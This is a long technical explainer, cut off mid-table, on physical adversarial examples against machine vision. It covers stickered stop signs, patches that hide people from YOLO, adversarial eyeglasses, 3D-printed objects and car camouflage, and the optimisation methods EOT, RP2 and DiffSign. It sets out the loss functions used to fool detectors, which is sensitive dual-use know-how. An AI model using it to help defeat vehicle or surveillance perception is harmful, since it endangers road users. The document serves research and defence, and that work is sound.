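# Physical-World Adversarial Examples Against Machine Perception, and How They Transfer Across Models, Sensors and Viewpoints

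## What is a physical adversarial example?

A physical adversarial example is a real object, such as a printed sticker or a patterned surface, designed to make a machine's perception system err. It is one kind of *adversarial example*, which is any input deliberately designed to make a trained model give a wrong output. The object reaches the model through a sensor, usually a camera, so the attacker needs no access to the computer running the model. Researchers have made such objects to fool face recognition, surveillance cameras and the software that finds road signs and vehicles for self-driving cars.

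The best-known physical adversarial examples involve stop signs. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put printed stickers on a real stop sign. A person would still see a stop sign, with odd markings that could pass for graffiti. The researchers filmed the sign from 30 feet away until it left the camera's view, and ran the video through YOLO v2, then a leading program for finding objects in images. YOLO v2 missed the sign in 210 of 247 frames indoors (85.0%) and 146 of 230 frames outdoors (63.5%).

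Those percentages are *attack success rates*, the share of trials in which an attack has its intended effect. Here, each trial is one frame of video. The rates do not measure how often a car driving toward the sign would miss it, and no car was used in the tests. Eykholt and colleagues also do not report a miss rate for a clean sign filmed the same way, so the stickers may not have caused all of the misses.

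### How a camera-based system gets from image to action

Light falls on the camera's sensor, and hardware and software called the image signal processor (ISP) turn the raw readings into an image. A neural network then processes the image through a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. The network's parameters, often millions of numbers, come from training on labelled examples.

The simplest vision network is a *classifier*, which takes an image and returns one label, or a probability for each label on a fixed list. It doesn't locate the object, and it works best when the object fills most of the frame.

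A self-driving car needs a *detector*, a model that outputs boxes around objects, each with a class and a confidence score. YOLO v2 divides the image into a 19 by 19 grid and proposes five boxes per cell, 1,805 in all. For each box, it predicts a position, a probability that the box contains any object, and a probability for each of 80 classes. The *confidence score* is the object probability multiplied by the highest class probability. The software discards every box that scores below the *detection threshold*, which Eykholt and colleagues set at 0.1. A box with an object probability of 0.6 and a stop-sign probability of 0.5 scores 0.3, so the software keeps it. If an attacker lowers either probability enough, the detector no longer reports the stop sign.

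Several surviving boxes usually cover the same object, so a step called non-max suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and discards others that overlap it heavily. The standard measure of *overlap* is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, which runs from 0 for separate boxes to 1 for identical ones. Faster R-CNN, the other detector in many of the early experiments, works in two stages, first proposing regions that might hold an object and then labeling each one.

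A score for comparing detectors has to cover both misses and false alarms. Suppose a test set has 100 stop signs and a detector draws 80 stop-sign boxes, 72 of them on real signs. Its precision is 72/80, or 90%, and its recall is 72/100, or 72%. A box counts as correct when its overlap with a hand-drawn one exceeds a set limit, often 0.5. Lowering the detection threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, so sweeping the threshold traces a curve of precision against recall. The area under that curve is the average precision for the class, and the mean over all classes is the *mean average precision* (mAP). A pattern that lowers mAP has made the detector worse over a whole test set, but mAP doesn't separate missed objects from invented ones, which are very different failures for a car on the road.

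In a vehicle, a *tracker* then links boxes from successive frames into one object with a position and a speed. It typically adds an object only after several detections, and keeps it through a few frames without a detection before dropping it. A *planner* chooses a path and a speed around the tracked objects, and a *controller* turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. A sticker that makes the detector miss a sign in scattered frames may therefore have no effect on the later stages, but the same number of misses in consecutive frames could make the tracker drop the sign.

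### From faint noise to a printed patch

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and gave the definition that most later work starts from. Others had already fooled trained models on purpose. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the idea back through work on spam filters in 2004 to theoretical work in 1988 in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It also credits Biggio and colleagues with independently finding a similar method in 2013.

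Let $x$ be an image written as $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, $f$ the classifier, and $l$ a wrong label of the attacker's choosing. The adversarial example is $x + r$, where $r$ solves:

minimise $\|r\|_2$ subject to $f(x + r) = l$ and $x + r \in [0,1]^m$

$r$ is the smallest change, in Euclidean distance, that turns the label into $l$ and leaves a valid image. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so Szegedy and colleagues approximated it with a standard optimiser that uses the network's gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each pixel.

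An average change of about 0.0065 on that 0-to-1 scale made AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, label randomly chosen photographs "ostrich". The direction of the change matters far more than its size. Changes of about 0.06 reduced a classifier's accuracy on handwritten digits to zero. Random noise of size 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

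Each of these perturbations was designed for a single image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) found single faint patterns that, when added to almost any photograph, change its label with high probability. But both methods alter every pixel of a digital file, which an attacker cannot do to a physical scene.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed adversarial images, photographed the printouts with a phone and gave the photographs to a classifier. Their simplest method takes one step along the gradient and changes each pixel by at most 16 of 255 levels. The classifier got 36.4% of those photographs right, compared with 79.8% for photographs of the clean images. Their most refined method fooled the classifier more often on the digital files but much less often on paper, with accuracy at 1.0% before printing and 60.0% after.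 Kurakin and colleagues suspect that printing and photographing destroy subtler changes more easily. The test conditions were mild, with normal indoor light and the camera pointing roughly straight at the page.

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, published the same year, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues found that printing and scanning a pattern shifted each pixel by 22.9 levels on average, far more than the 1.7 averaged by the digital perturbations that fooled their face-recognition network. They therefore abandoned faint patterns and confined the changes to the frames of a pair of glasses, where the colours could change as much as necessary. Three of the researchers wore printed frames in front of a camera, indoors and at a fixed distance. The networks misidentified each of them in at least 80% of images, though one wearer needed larger frames to reach that rate against one of the networks.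 Success at impersonating a specific person varied more. One wearer was taken for the assigned target in 87.87% of images and another in 16.13%. When the researchers required a minimum confidence before accepting a match, those rates fell to 48.48% and zero.

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed an attack that did not depend on a particular object or wearer. An *adversarial patch* is a bounded printed region whose pattern can use any colours, and theirs worked almost anywhere in the scene. They optimised its average effect over many backgrounds, positions, sizes and rotations, a technique known as Expectation over Transformation (EOT). In the demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the patch was also on the table, the classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. Pasting in a picture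 of an ordinary toaster worked much less well, so most of the effect came from the designed pattern. Brown and colleagues think the patch works because a classifier that must give one label to a scene with several things in it learns to go by the most salient one, and an optimised patch can be more salient than any real object.

The pattern can also cover a solid object. Athalye and colleagues, cited by Brown and colleagues, 3D-printed a turtle with a surface designed to make networks classify it as a rifle at different orientations and scales.

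None of these objects fits the 2013 definition, since a loud patch is neither small nor invisible. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, propose one that does fit. The model $F$ must give a wrong answer on

$x_{adv} = x + R(M(\delta), c)$

where $\delta$ is the pattern as it exists on the designer's computer, $M$ is manufacturing (printing, for instance), $c$ stands for the conditions at the scene, and $R$ is what the sensor makes of the manufactured object under those conditions. In place of a tiny numerical limit on the change, they ask only that people not find the result suspicious. The plus sign is a little loose for a patch, which replaces the pixels behind it. But the formula puts the difficulty in the right place, because $M$ and $R$ both lose information and the attacker has no control over $c$.

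Chi, Msahli and colleagues (2025) nevertheless argue in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World* that attackers have the advantage in the physical world, where they have more freedom to act covertly, while defenders usually have the advantage in the digital sphere. Making a roadside pattern work is harder than editing a file, but attackers can still have the advantage because a carmaker can't control what people leave beside the road.

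### What the attacker knows and wants

In a *white-box* setting the attacker knows the target model's structure and parameters and can compute its gradients directly. Researchers study this case because it tests a system against the worst adversary. *Black-box* attackers know little or nothing about the internals, which NIST considers the most practical assumption. (Partial knowledge, such as the structure without the parameters, goes by the name *gray-box*.)

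A black-box attacker who can submit inputs and read the outputs can mount a *query-based* attack by repeatedly making small changes to the input and checking how the confidence score or final label changes. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. That many queries are easy to make against an online service, but against a car, each one could mean holding up a new object and somehow reading the software's output. The alternative is *black-box transfer*, in which the attacker designs the pattern on a *surrogate model* they can inspect, then applies it to the unknown target without further adjustment.

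Attacks also differ in their goals. The stickered stop sign was a *hiding attack*, which keeps the system from detecting a real object. Against YOLO v2, that means pushing the stop-sign score below the threshold in all 1,805 boxes, because a single box above it counts as a detection. An *appearing attack* makes the system detect an object that is not there. Eykholt and colleagues also made stickers that caused YOLO v2 to detect nonexistent stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video, though they call these results preliminary. In a *misclassifying attack*, the system still detects the object but gives it the wrong label, either one the attacker has chosen (a targeted attack) or any wrong label (untargeted).

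*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reported a targeted attack in which stickers on a stop sign made a road-sign classifier misread it in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of frames filmed from a moving vehicle. Later that year, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that YOLO and Faster R-CNN, when run on the images and videos from that work, detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

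The two results do not conflict, because the classifier only had to choose between types of sign. The detectors had to find a sign anywhere in a scene and at any size, and nobody had optimised the stickers to prevent that. A success rate against a classifier is therefore no evidence about a detector. The title included the word "currently", and detectors were fooled within a year. *ShapeShifter* (2018) presented stop signs that Faster R-CNN consistently misidentified as other objects in drive-by tests, and Eykholt and colleagues demonstrated their hiding attack on YOLO v2.

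### What falls outside the term

An adversarial sticker on a stop sign is supposed to disrupt a detector much more than a plain sticker of the same size would, while people still read the sign correctly. Covering the sign with a bag or taking it down also makes a detector miss it, but neither requires any knowledge of the model, and a human driver would miss the sign too. Each experiment needs to test a plain sticker as well, because otherwise it can't separate the effect of the design from the effect of covering part of the sign.

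Crude methods are common outside the laboratory. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification. NIST lists the methods as masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of other people. Attackers who got past a commercial phishing-page detector mostly cropped, masked or blurred their images.

Signal injection can create false readings without a deceptive object in the scene. For example, an attacker can fire a laser at a LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) or send radio waves at a radar. Other attacks tamper with the sensor itself. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a pattern of dots on a camera's lens that makes a classifier mislabel what the camera sees. In one case, the classifier reliably mistook a keyboard for a computer mouse. The attacker needs physical access to the camera,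 and the same dots then affect every image it takes.

Definitions of "physical" vary. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, include anything done before the camera forms the image, such as putting a film on the lens or using a laser. Under the narrower definition, the attacker alters the object being observed and leaves the sensor untouched. A pattern of light projected onto a sign falls somewhere between, since it changes the sign's appearance for every camera, as paint would, but lasts only while the projector is on. The distinction matters when interpreting success rates, because an attacker who controls the lens can affect every image, whereas one who leaves a print by the roadside depends on how the camera happens to see it.

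Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the model learns something wrong, sometimes with a hidden trigger, or *backdoor*, that sets off the error later. An adversarial example doesn't require tampering with training. Sharif and colleagues explicitly rule out poisoning by assuming that the attacker can attack the face-recognition system only after it has been trained.

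### Four kinds of transfer

A pattern designed for one set-up may not work under other viewing conditions, on another model, with another sensor, or against a whole vehicle or robot instead of a single model. The stop-sign experiment varied two of these. Eykholt and colleagues tested a printed poster that covered the whole sign as well as the stickers, and they ran the videos through Faster R-CNN, a model they had not used in the design.

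| Frames with no stop sign reported | YOLO v2 (white-box) | Faster R-CNN (black-box transfer) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stickers, indoors | 85.0% | 58.9% |
| Stickers, outdoors | 63.5% | 18.9% |
| Poster, indoors | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Poster, outdoors | 72.5% | 40.2% |

The columns show transfer across *viewing conditions* (distance, angle, light or background) for a fixed model, and the rows show transfer across *models*. When both changed, the stickers' success rate fell from 85.0% to 18.9%. Changing the model did not lower the poster's success rate indoors, but lowered it considerably outdoors. These figures may overstate transfer, because this version of Faster R-CNN reports only boxes that score at least 80%, and a threshold that high makes the detector more likely to miss any sign.

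Szegedy and colleagues, who introduced the term "adversarial example", also showed that these examples can transfer between models. They altered images of handwritten digits until one network misclassified all of them, then tested other networks on the same images. A network with different layer sizes but the same training data misclassified 26.2%. A network with the same layers but entirely separate training data misclassified 5.9%, not far above the roughly 2.5% error rate for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the changes by more than half, to a size of 0.1, the two rates rose to 98% and 43%, while the rate for noise barely changed.

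The table does not cover transfer across sensors, because both detectors received video from the same camera. Another camera, with its own lens and ISP, may render the same print differently. LiDAR and radar do not record printed colours as a camera does, so a pattern that relies on colour alone may have little effect on them.

A *system-level effect* is a change in what the whole vehicle or robot does, rather than an error in one model. Eykholt and colleagues left such effects as an open question, but they expected a real vehicle to act on the majority of its frames. Outdoors, their stickers fooled YOLO v2 in 63.5% of frames and Faster R-CNN in 18.9%, so under that rule the attack would succeed only against YOLO v2. A vehicle that brakes after a single confident detection would stop for the sign in both cases.

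## How is a printed pattern made to survive the camera?

A pattern that fools a model on a computer may fail once it is printed, placed in a real scene and photographed, because each step changes it. Designers therefore simulate these changes while computing the pattern, and search for one that still fools the model despite them.

### What each step destroys

The losses start at the printer, which can produce only a limited range of colours. It may also shift the colours within that range, as Eykholt and colleagues point out. A coarse printer or rough paper also loses some of the detail, according to Wang, Liu and colleagues. Colour 3D printing is even less accurate. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, found significant colour errors in their printed objects, and the errors differed from one print to the next.

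Fine detail disappears with distance. If a pattern alternates black and white dots, and the camera is so far away that one pixel covers several of them, the pixel records their average, a flat grey. The model then receives none of the pattern. Blur has much the same effect, and in dim light the sensor adds noise that can hide faint differences in colour.

An attacker who prints a pattern also can't control exactly how it lines up with the camera's pixels. Someone editing a file knows which pixel each change will land on, but a real sign shifts, shrinks and tilts in the frame as the camera moves. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio avoided this problem in their early printed-photograph experiment. Each image had guide marks printed beside it, according to Athalye and colleagues, so that software could warp and crop the photograph back to the original square.

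*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* measured how much misalignment weakens the attack. The researchers first cropped every photograph of their stickered stop sign by hand before classifying it. When they cropped at random instead, keeping most of the sign in view, the rate at which the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label fell from 100% to an average of 70%. Against a second classifier, it fell from 80% to 60%.

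### Optimising over many views at once

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) builds these disturbances into the search. For a hiding attack, the designer looks for the pattern $p$ that solves:

minimise $\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\,[\,S(x, t(p))\,] + \alpha\,TV(p) + \beta\,NPS(p)$

Here $x$ is a photograph containing the object to hide, and $t$ is a random transformation such as a rotation, a change of size or brightness, or added noise. The computer transforms the pattern, pastes it into the photograph and runs the detector. $S$ is the highest score the detector gives the object, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over photographs and transformations. The last two terms penalise patterns that a printer or camera would spoil, and the designer chooses the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by trial and error.

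The computer can't average over every possible view, so it draws a small random batch of views at each step. It follows the gradient from the score back through the detector and the transformation to the pattern's pixels, then adjusts those pixels slightly. The detector's parameters stay fixed. Every transformation must be differentiable, meaning that the computer can calculate how a small change in the pattern would change the result.

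$TV$ stands for *total variation*, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, calculate it as:

$TV(p) = \sum_k \sqrt{d_k^2 + r_k^2}$

where $d_k$ is the difference between pixel $k$ and the pixel below it, and $r_k$ is the difference between pixel $k$ and the one to its right. A pixel that matches both neighbours adds nothing. If it differs from them by 0.3 and 0.4, it adds 0.5. Minimising the sum favours broad areas of similar colour, which survive the camera's averaging much better than isolated dots.

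The *non-printability score* ($NPS$), which Sharif and colleagues introduced for their eyeglass frames, measures how far the pattern's colours are from a list of colours the printer can produce. Thys and colleagues add up each pixel's distance to the nearest printable colour, while the stop-sign researchers multiply each pixel's distances to all the printable colours. If a printer can produce only two greys, 0.2 and 0.7, a pixel of 0.3 scores 0.1 in the nearest-colour version and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 in the product version. Both versions give zero when the pixel exactly matches a printable grey.

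A fixed list of colours helps only if the printer reproduces them the same way each time. Because their 3D prints varied in colour, Athalye and colleagues treated colour error as another random transformation and looked for a pattern that would work despite it.

A small example shows what the average can hide. Suppose a detector reports an object when its score reaches 0.5, and a designer compares three patterns in three views. (The example leaves out the two penalties.)

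| Pattern | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | Mean score | Views in which the object is hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1 of 3 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 3 of 3 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 2 of 3 |

A designer who optimised for View 1 alone would choose A, which fails in every other view. With EOT, which averages the scores across views, the designer would choose C instead, even though only B hides the object in every view. Lowering a score from 0.35 to 0.10 improves the mean even though the object was already hidden at 0.35, and that improvement outweighs C's complete failure in View 3.

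Real patterns also fail at some camera angles. In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) mapped the angles at which detectors still found cars covered in adversarial camouflage, a pattern spread over the car's surface. Three EOT-based methods failed at similar angles. Lou and colleagues attribute this to the car's shape and the parts the pattern didn't cover, which make some views hard for any design.

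To address this, they sample the hard views more often. They divide the viewing conditions into bins, keep a running score of how badly the pattern fails in each, and sample each bin with probability proportional to $\exp(\text{score}/\tau)$, where $\tau$ sets how strongly the sampling favours hard cases. With $\tau = 1$, View 3 of pattern C would get about half the samples instead of a third.

Lou and colleagues prove that this sampling follows the gradient of $\tau \log \sum_i \exp(s_i/\tau)$, a smooth upper bound on the worst score, where $s_i$ is the score in view $i$. In the example, the bound is 1.45 for B and 1.49 for C, so B is now preferred. The match is exact only if the table holds current scores. The actual procedure is an approximation because it uses a running average, which lags behind them. It also covers only the conditions the designer thought to simulate.

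### The turtle and the stop sign

Athalye and colleagues introduced EOT with a slightly different goal, which was to make a classifier give a particular wrong label. They maximised the average log-probability of that label, minus a penalty for the visible difference between the altered object and the original. They measured this difference after the transformation, as the classifier would receive it.

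For a solid object, $p$ is the colour pattern on its surface and $t$ includes rendering the object from some angle. With a fixed pose and simple lighting, this rendering is easy to differentiate because each pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant. The computer works out the weights for each new pose and uses them to calculate the gradient.

The researchers tested 10 objects in simulation, each with 20 randomly chosen target labels. The classifier gave the target label in 83.4% of views on average, but the rate was much lower for some combinations of object and label. Flat images, which faced a narrower set of transformations, reached 96.4%. The solid objects needed changes about 100 times larger than the flat images did, by the researchers' measure. A pattern generally has to be more visible to survive a wider range of conditions.

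They then 3D-printed two of the objects, a turtle and a baseball, and took 100 photographs of each while moving around it.

| Printed object | Target label | Other wrong label | Correct label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turtle (target: rifle) | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball (target: espresso) | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised ordinary prints of both objects every time, so the surface pattern caused the errors. Many of the wrong labels that missed the target were similar to it. After "rifle", the classifier most often labelled the turtle "revolver" or "holster". The researchers chose the viewpoints informally, so 82% is the rate for their photographs, not an estimate for a random view. The simulation covered every rotation and a wide range of brightness but varied the camera's distance by only a fifth. EOT doesn't guarantee that a pattern will work outside the conditions used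 to design it.

The stop-sign stickers came from an algorithm called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. It minimises:

$\lambda \|M \cdot \delta\|_p + NPS + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\, J(f(x_i + T_i(M \cdot \delta)), y^*)$

$\delta$ is the change to the sign, and the mask $M$ restricts it to sticker-shaped areas. The first term keeps the change small. $J$ measures how far the classifier $f$ is from giving the attacker's chosen label $y^*$. Each $x_i$ is an image of the sign, and $T_i$ rotates and scales the stickers to match it.

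The RP2 method differs from the turtle work mainly in its $x_i$, which include real photographs, taken at various distances and angles and in varied light, as well as synthetic variations. The RP2 team argues that simulation alone can miss subtle physical effects. Athalye and colleagues object that collecting and preparing so many photographs takes a lot of work, and that the approach doesn't extend to solid objects, where no simple mapping links the surface pattern to the image. Using photographs makes sense for a flat sign, but some form of rendering is hard to avoid for a solid object like the turtle.

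The RP2 team tested on two road-sign classifiers they had trained themselves, one on American signs and the other mostly on German ones. In stationary tests, they photographed each altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, up to 40 feet away. In drive-by tests, they filmed from a car moving at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame.

| Altered sign | Classifier | Stationary photographs with the chosen label | Drive-by frames with the chosen label |
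| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop sign, full poster | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stop sign, graffiti-style lettering | American | 66.7% | not reported |
| Right-turn sign, poster | American | 73.3% | not reported |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

An altered sign counted as a success only if the classifier had correctly read an unaltered one from the same position. This control excludes views in which the classifier would have failed anyway. But each success rate from the stationary tests is based on only 15 photographs, and some of the successes were narrow. In one of the views counted toward the stickers' 100% success rate, the classifier gave "speed limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31. The American classifier was also a small network that chose among only 17 types of sign.

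### Why a detector is harder to fool

*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* reported that the same signs failed against ordinary detectors. RP2 had optimised for a single prediction about one well-cropped sign, whereas hiding a sign from a detector requires controlling many predictions at once.

In YOLO v2, different grid cells handle the sign as it moves across the frame, so the pattern has to work on whichever cells it falls in. Eykholt and colleagues therefore added changes of position, size and perspective to the simulated views. They also replaced RP2's loss with the highest stop-sign probability in any box:

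$J_d(x) = \max_{s,b} P(s, b, \text{stop sign})$

where $s$ runs over the grid cells and $b$ over the boxes in each. This fits the goal of hiding, but it can slow the search, since pushing down the top box may simply leave its neighbour as the new maximum. A smoothness penalty took the place of RP2's limit on the size of the change.

Faster R-CNN adds another obstacle, because many of the regions it proposes overlap. One region may hold the whole sign, while another holds half of it and some background. *ShapeShifter* averages the classification loss over all the regions to push each one towards the wrong label. But the detector also discards redundant regions before it classifies the rest, and a gradient can't pass through that yes-or-no decision. At each step, the researchers therefore ran the proposal stage first, treated the surviving regions as fixed, and optimised only the classification.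 This ignores how the pattern affects the choice of regions, but it still produced signs that fooled the detector.

Unlike stop signs, people differ in shape, clothing and pose. Thys and colleagues tried to hide people from the YOLO v2 detector with a single patch. They ran the detector on street photographs, pasted the current patch onto each person it found, applied random rotations, scaling, noise and lighting changes, and adjusted the patch to lower the detection scores that remained.

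YOLO v2's confidence score is the product of the object probability and the "person" probability. Thys and colleagues tried minimising each probability separately and minimising their product, and compared the resulting patches with a patch of random noise.

| Patch | People still detected |
| --- | --- |
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Minimises "person" probability | 77.6% |
| Minimises the product | 39.3% |
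| Minimises object probability | 26.5% |

The noise patch caused a loss of about 13 points, presumably by covering part of the person, and the best design caused a loss of another 61. Patches optimized to lower only the "person" probability did little better than noise. They tended to make the detector assign the person to another class, and one patch that included the class score in its objective ended up looking like a teddy bear to both the detector and people.

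The table's results come from patches pasted digitally into test photographs, and the 100% figure is guaranteed because the detector's own output served as the ground truth. For printed patches, Thys and colleagues give only video examples and say that the patches seem to work quite well. The failures in the digital tests mostly involved patches outside their usual position on the body. The simulation had always put the patch in the same place, so the objective did not reward patterns that worked elsewhere.

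### From flat pasting to 3D rendering

Pasting a rotated and rescaled square into a photograph simulates a poster fairly well, but it simulates a pattern on a car door or a shirt poorly. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) notes that patches on flat surfaces also work only from certain viewpoints. Camouflage that covers the whole object can in principle work from all sides.

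To design a pattern for a 3D object, researchers start with a 3D model of the object and a *texture map*, a flat image that wraps around its surface. A *differentiable renderer* draws the object from any angle and lets them compute the gradient of the detector's score with respect to the texture. This approach extends the turtle method to more realistic images. A 2022 method used a neural network as the renderer to reproduce effects such as shadows, and a 2024 method added varied weather.

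*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) argues that how well the renderer reproduces real scenes largely limits how effective an attack can be. Most methods have relied on driving simulators, but *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) points out that these offer few vehicle models and scenes and don't look quite like the real world. Its method edits real photographs of vehicles instead, which widens the range of scenes. However, each edited photograph shows a vehicle from only one side, and a physical version would need a pattern that is consistent from every side.

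Another way to avoid the simulator's car is to reconstruct a real object from photographs. Lou and colleagues use 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs and adjusts them until the rendered images match the photographs. In the standard version, each blob can change colour with the viewing direction to capture reflections. During an attack, this lets the optimiser create a different pattern for every camera angle, which no printer could reproduce. Lou and colleagues therefore separate the surface's own colour from the light falling on it and optimise only the surface colour, so the same pattern must work from every view. This separation also lets them vary the lighting during the search. For people, whose clothes fold and stretch, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes similar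 work with neural rendering of moving bodies.

In tests on 4,320 simulated images, the *R-PGA* pattern reduced YOLO v3's average precision for cars from 0.525 without camouflage to 0.023. An earlier version by the same group had already reduced it to 0.032. Better lighting and harder sampling therefore had little left to improve on YOLO v3, the detector used for the design, and most of the gain appeared on other detectors. The test images came from CARLA, a driving simulator whose realism Lou and colleagues criticise. Using it made comparison with older methods easier, but the results are weak evidence of how the pattern would perform on real roads. The group's physical tests used a toy car at 1:24 scale.

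### Patterns from image generators

All of these methods adjust colours directly, and the results usually look unlike ordinary printed designs. Image generators have offered an alternative since about 2023. A *diffusion model* starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture, often guided by a text description. The attacker optimises the starting noise, or the numbers that encode the text, without changing the model, so that the finished picture also fools the detector. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a survey from 2026, lists several variants aimed at YOLO, Faster R-CNN and newer detectors. One of these variants still relies on EOT.

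*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for an appearing attack called DiffSign, which aims to make a picture that looks like graffiti or a logo to people but that a detector classifies as a road sign. One loss raises the detector's score for the chosen sign, and another keeps the picture close to the text description, as measured by CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Running gradients back through every denoising step would be slow, so DiffSign uses a formula that goes directly from the finished picture to the starting noise.

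Their detection loss avoids the problem in the three-view example. It penalises a box only while its score is below the detection threshold, so raising the score further does not reduce the loss. The equivalent for a hiding attack would penalise only scores above the threshold. Pattern B would then have zero penalty and pattern C would not, even though the objective is still an average.

Detectors reported the intended sign in 83.3% of video frames shot outdoors at several distances and angles and in different light conditions. Producing a pattern took 27 minutes, compared with 47 and 63 minutes for two methods that work on pixels. Ma and colleagues attribute the saving to EOT, because generated pictures needed far fewer rounds of simulated transformations. Part of the reason may be that generators tend to produce large, coherent shapes, which the total-variation penalty also encourages,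 but Ma and colleagues say the mechanism remains poorly understood.

The method needs the detection loss as well as the generator. In digital tests, removing that loss cut the success rate for stop signs from 82.2% to 0.9%. The method also depends on what the generator has learned. For Chinese speed-limit signs, which the generator had learned little about, the success rate was 14.6%, but starting from an image of a real sign raised it to 82.5%.

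A method that starts from a real sign may produce a picture that simply looks like a stop sign, which would be a fake sign and not an adversarial example. Removing the text-matching loss raised the success rate slightly to 88.6%, but the pictures often contained the word "STOP". When Ma and colleagues asked 121 people whether they saw a real sign in the images, 21% said yes for the finished patterns and 90% for genuine signs. Most people therefore did not mistake the patterns for real signs, but only 41% thought them likely to appear in daily life. The figures for the two pixel-based methods were lower, at 12% and 14%.

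## Does the effect hold across distance, angle and light?

As a car approaches a stop sign, the sign gets larger in the camera's image, moves towards the edge of the frame and appears at a slightly more oblique angle. The light may change too. EOT optimizes a pattern to work across some of this variation, but it can't help if the pattern covers too few pixels in the image to preserve its details.

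### How many pixels a patch covers

An object of real width $W$ that faces the camera at distance $Z$ has a width in pixels of

$w = fW/Z$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a sign 0.75 m wide spans 1,200 × 0.75 / 10 = 90 pixels at 10 m. Turning the sign by an angle $\theta$ multiplies its width by roughly $\cos\theta$, so at 60 degrees it looks half as wide. A square patch a third as wide as the sign gets the following:

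| Distance | Sign width | Patch width, facing the camera | Patch width at 60 degrees | Pixels in the patch, facing the camera |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 m | 90 | 30 | 15 | 900 |
| 30 m | 30 | 10 | 5 | 100 |
| 60 m | 15 | 5 | 2.5 | 25 |

At 60 m the pattern has to fit into 25 pixels. Many detectors also shrink the image before processing it. If a detector reduces the image to a third of its width, the patch at 30 m is only about 3 pixels wide.

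When a vehicle approaches a road sign normally, distance matters more than angle. If the sign stands 3 m to the side of the camera's path and faces the traffic, the camera sees it 3 degrees off-axis at 60 m and 17 degrees off-axis at 10 m. Even at 10 m, the sign looks only 4% narrower than it would head-on. Steep angles matter more for clothing and parked cars, and for cameras mounted high above a street.

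In most tests, printed patches become less effective with distance, as expected. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a detector's average precision recovered from 60% to 85% as the distance grew to 9 m. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports that attacks on road signs worked about as well at different angles but less well at longer distances. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) also found that the effect tended to weaken with distance, though erratically.

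The early stop-sign tests covered only short distances. Eykholt and colleagues began filming at 30 feet, where the sign in the example above would span nearly 100 pixels. The RP2 team's stationary photographs went out to 40 feet, where it would span about 74. A car at 50 km/h that brakes gently needs about 32 m (105 feet) to stop, so it would have to detect the sign from much farther away than either test covered.

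### The 2017 dispute

*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) argued that a moving camera would defeat these attacks. Lu and colleagues attached printed stop signs, some altered and some not, to a real sign and drove towards it while YOLO processed two frames a second. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. In one run it labelled the sign a sports ball in two frames and read it correctly in the others. They concluded that a majority vote over recent frames would be enough to protect a car. But at 50 km/h a car travels about 7 m between frames at that rate, so the camera would capture very few close views.

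They also printed 100 stop signs on ordinary paper, unaltered and with three kinds of digital perturbation, and photographed them from two distances. The prints were small, so these distances correspond to a few metres for a full-sized sign.

| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| One large gradient step | 57% | 29% |
| Many small gradient steps | 29% | 27% |
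| Szegedy and colleagues' method | 34% | 33% |

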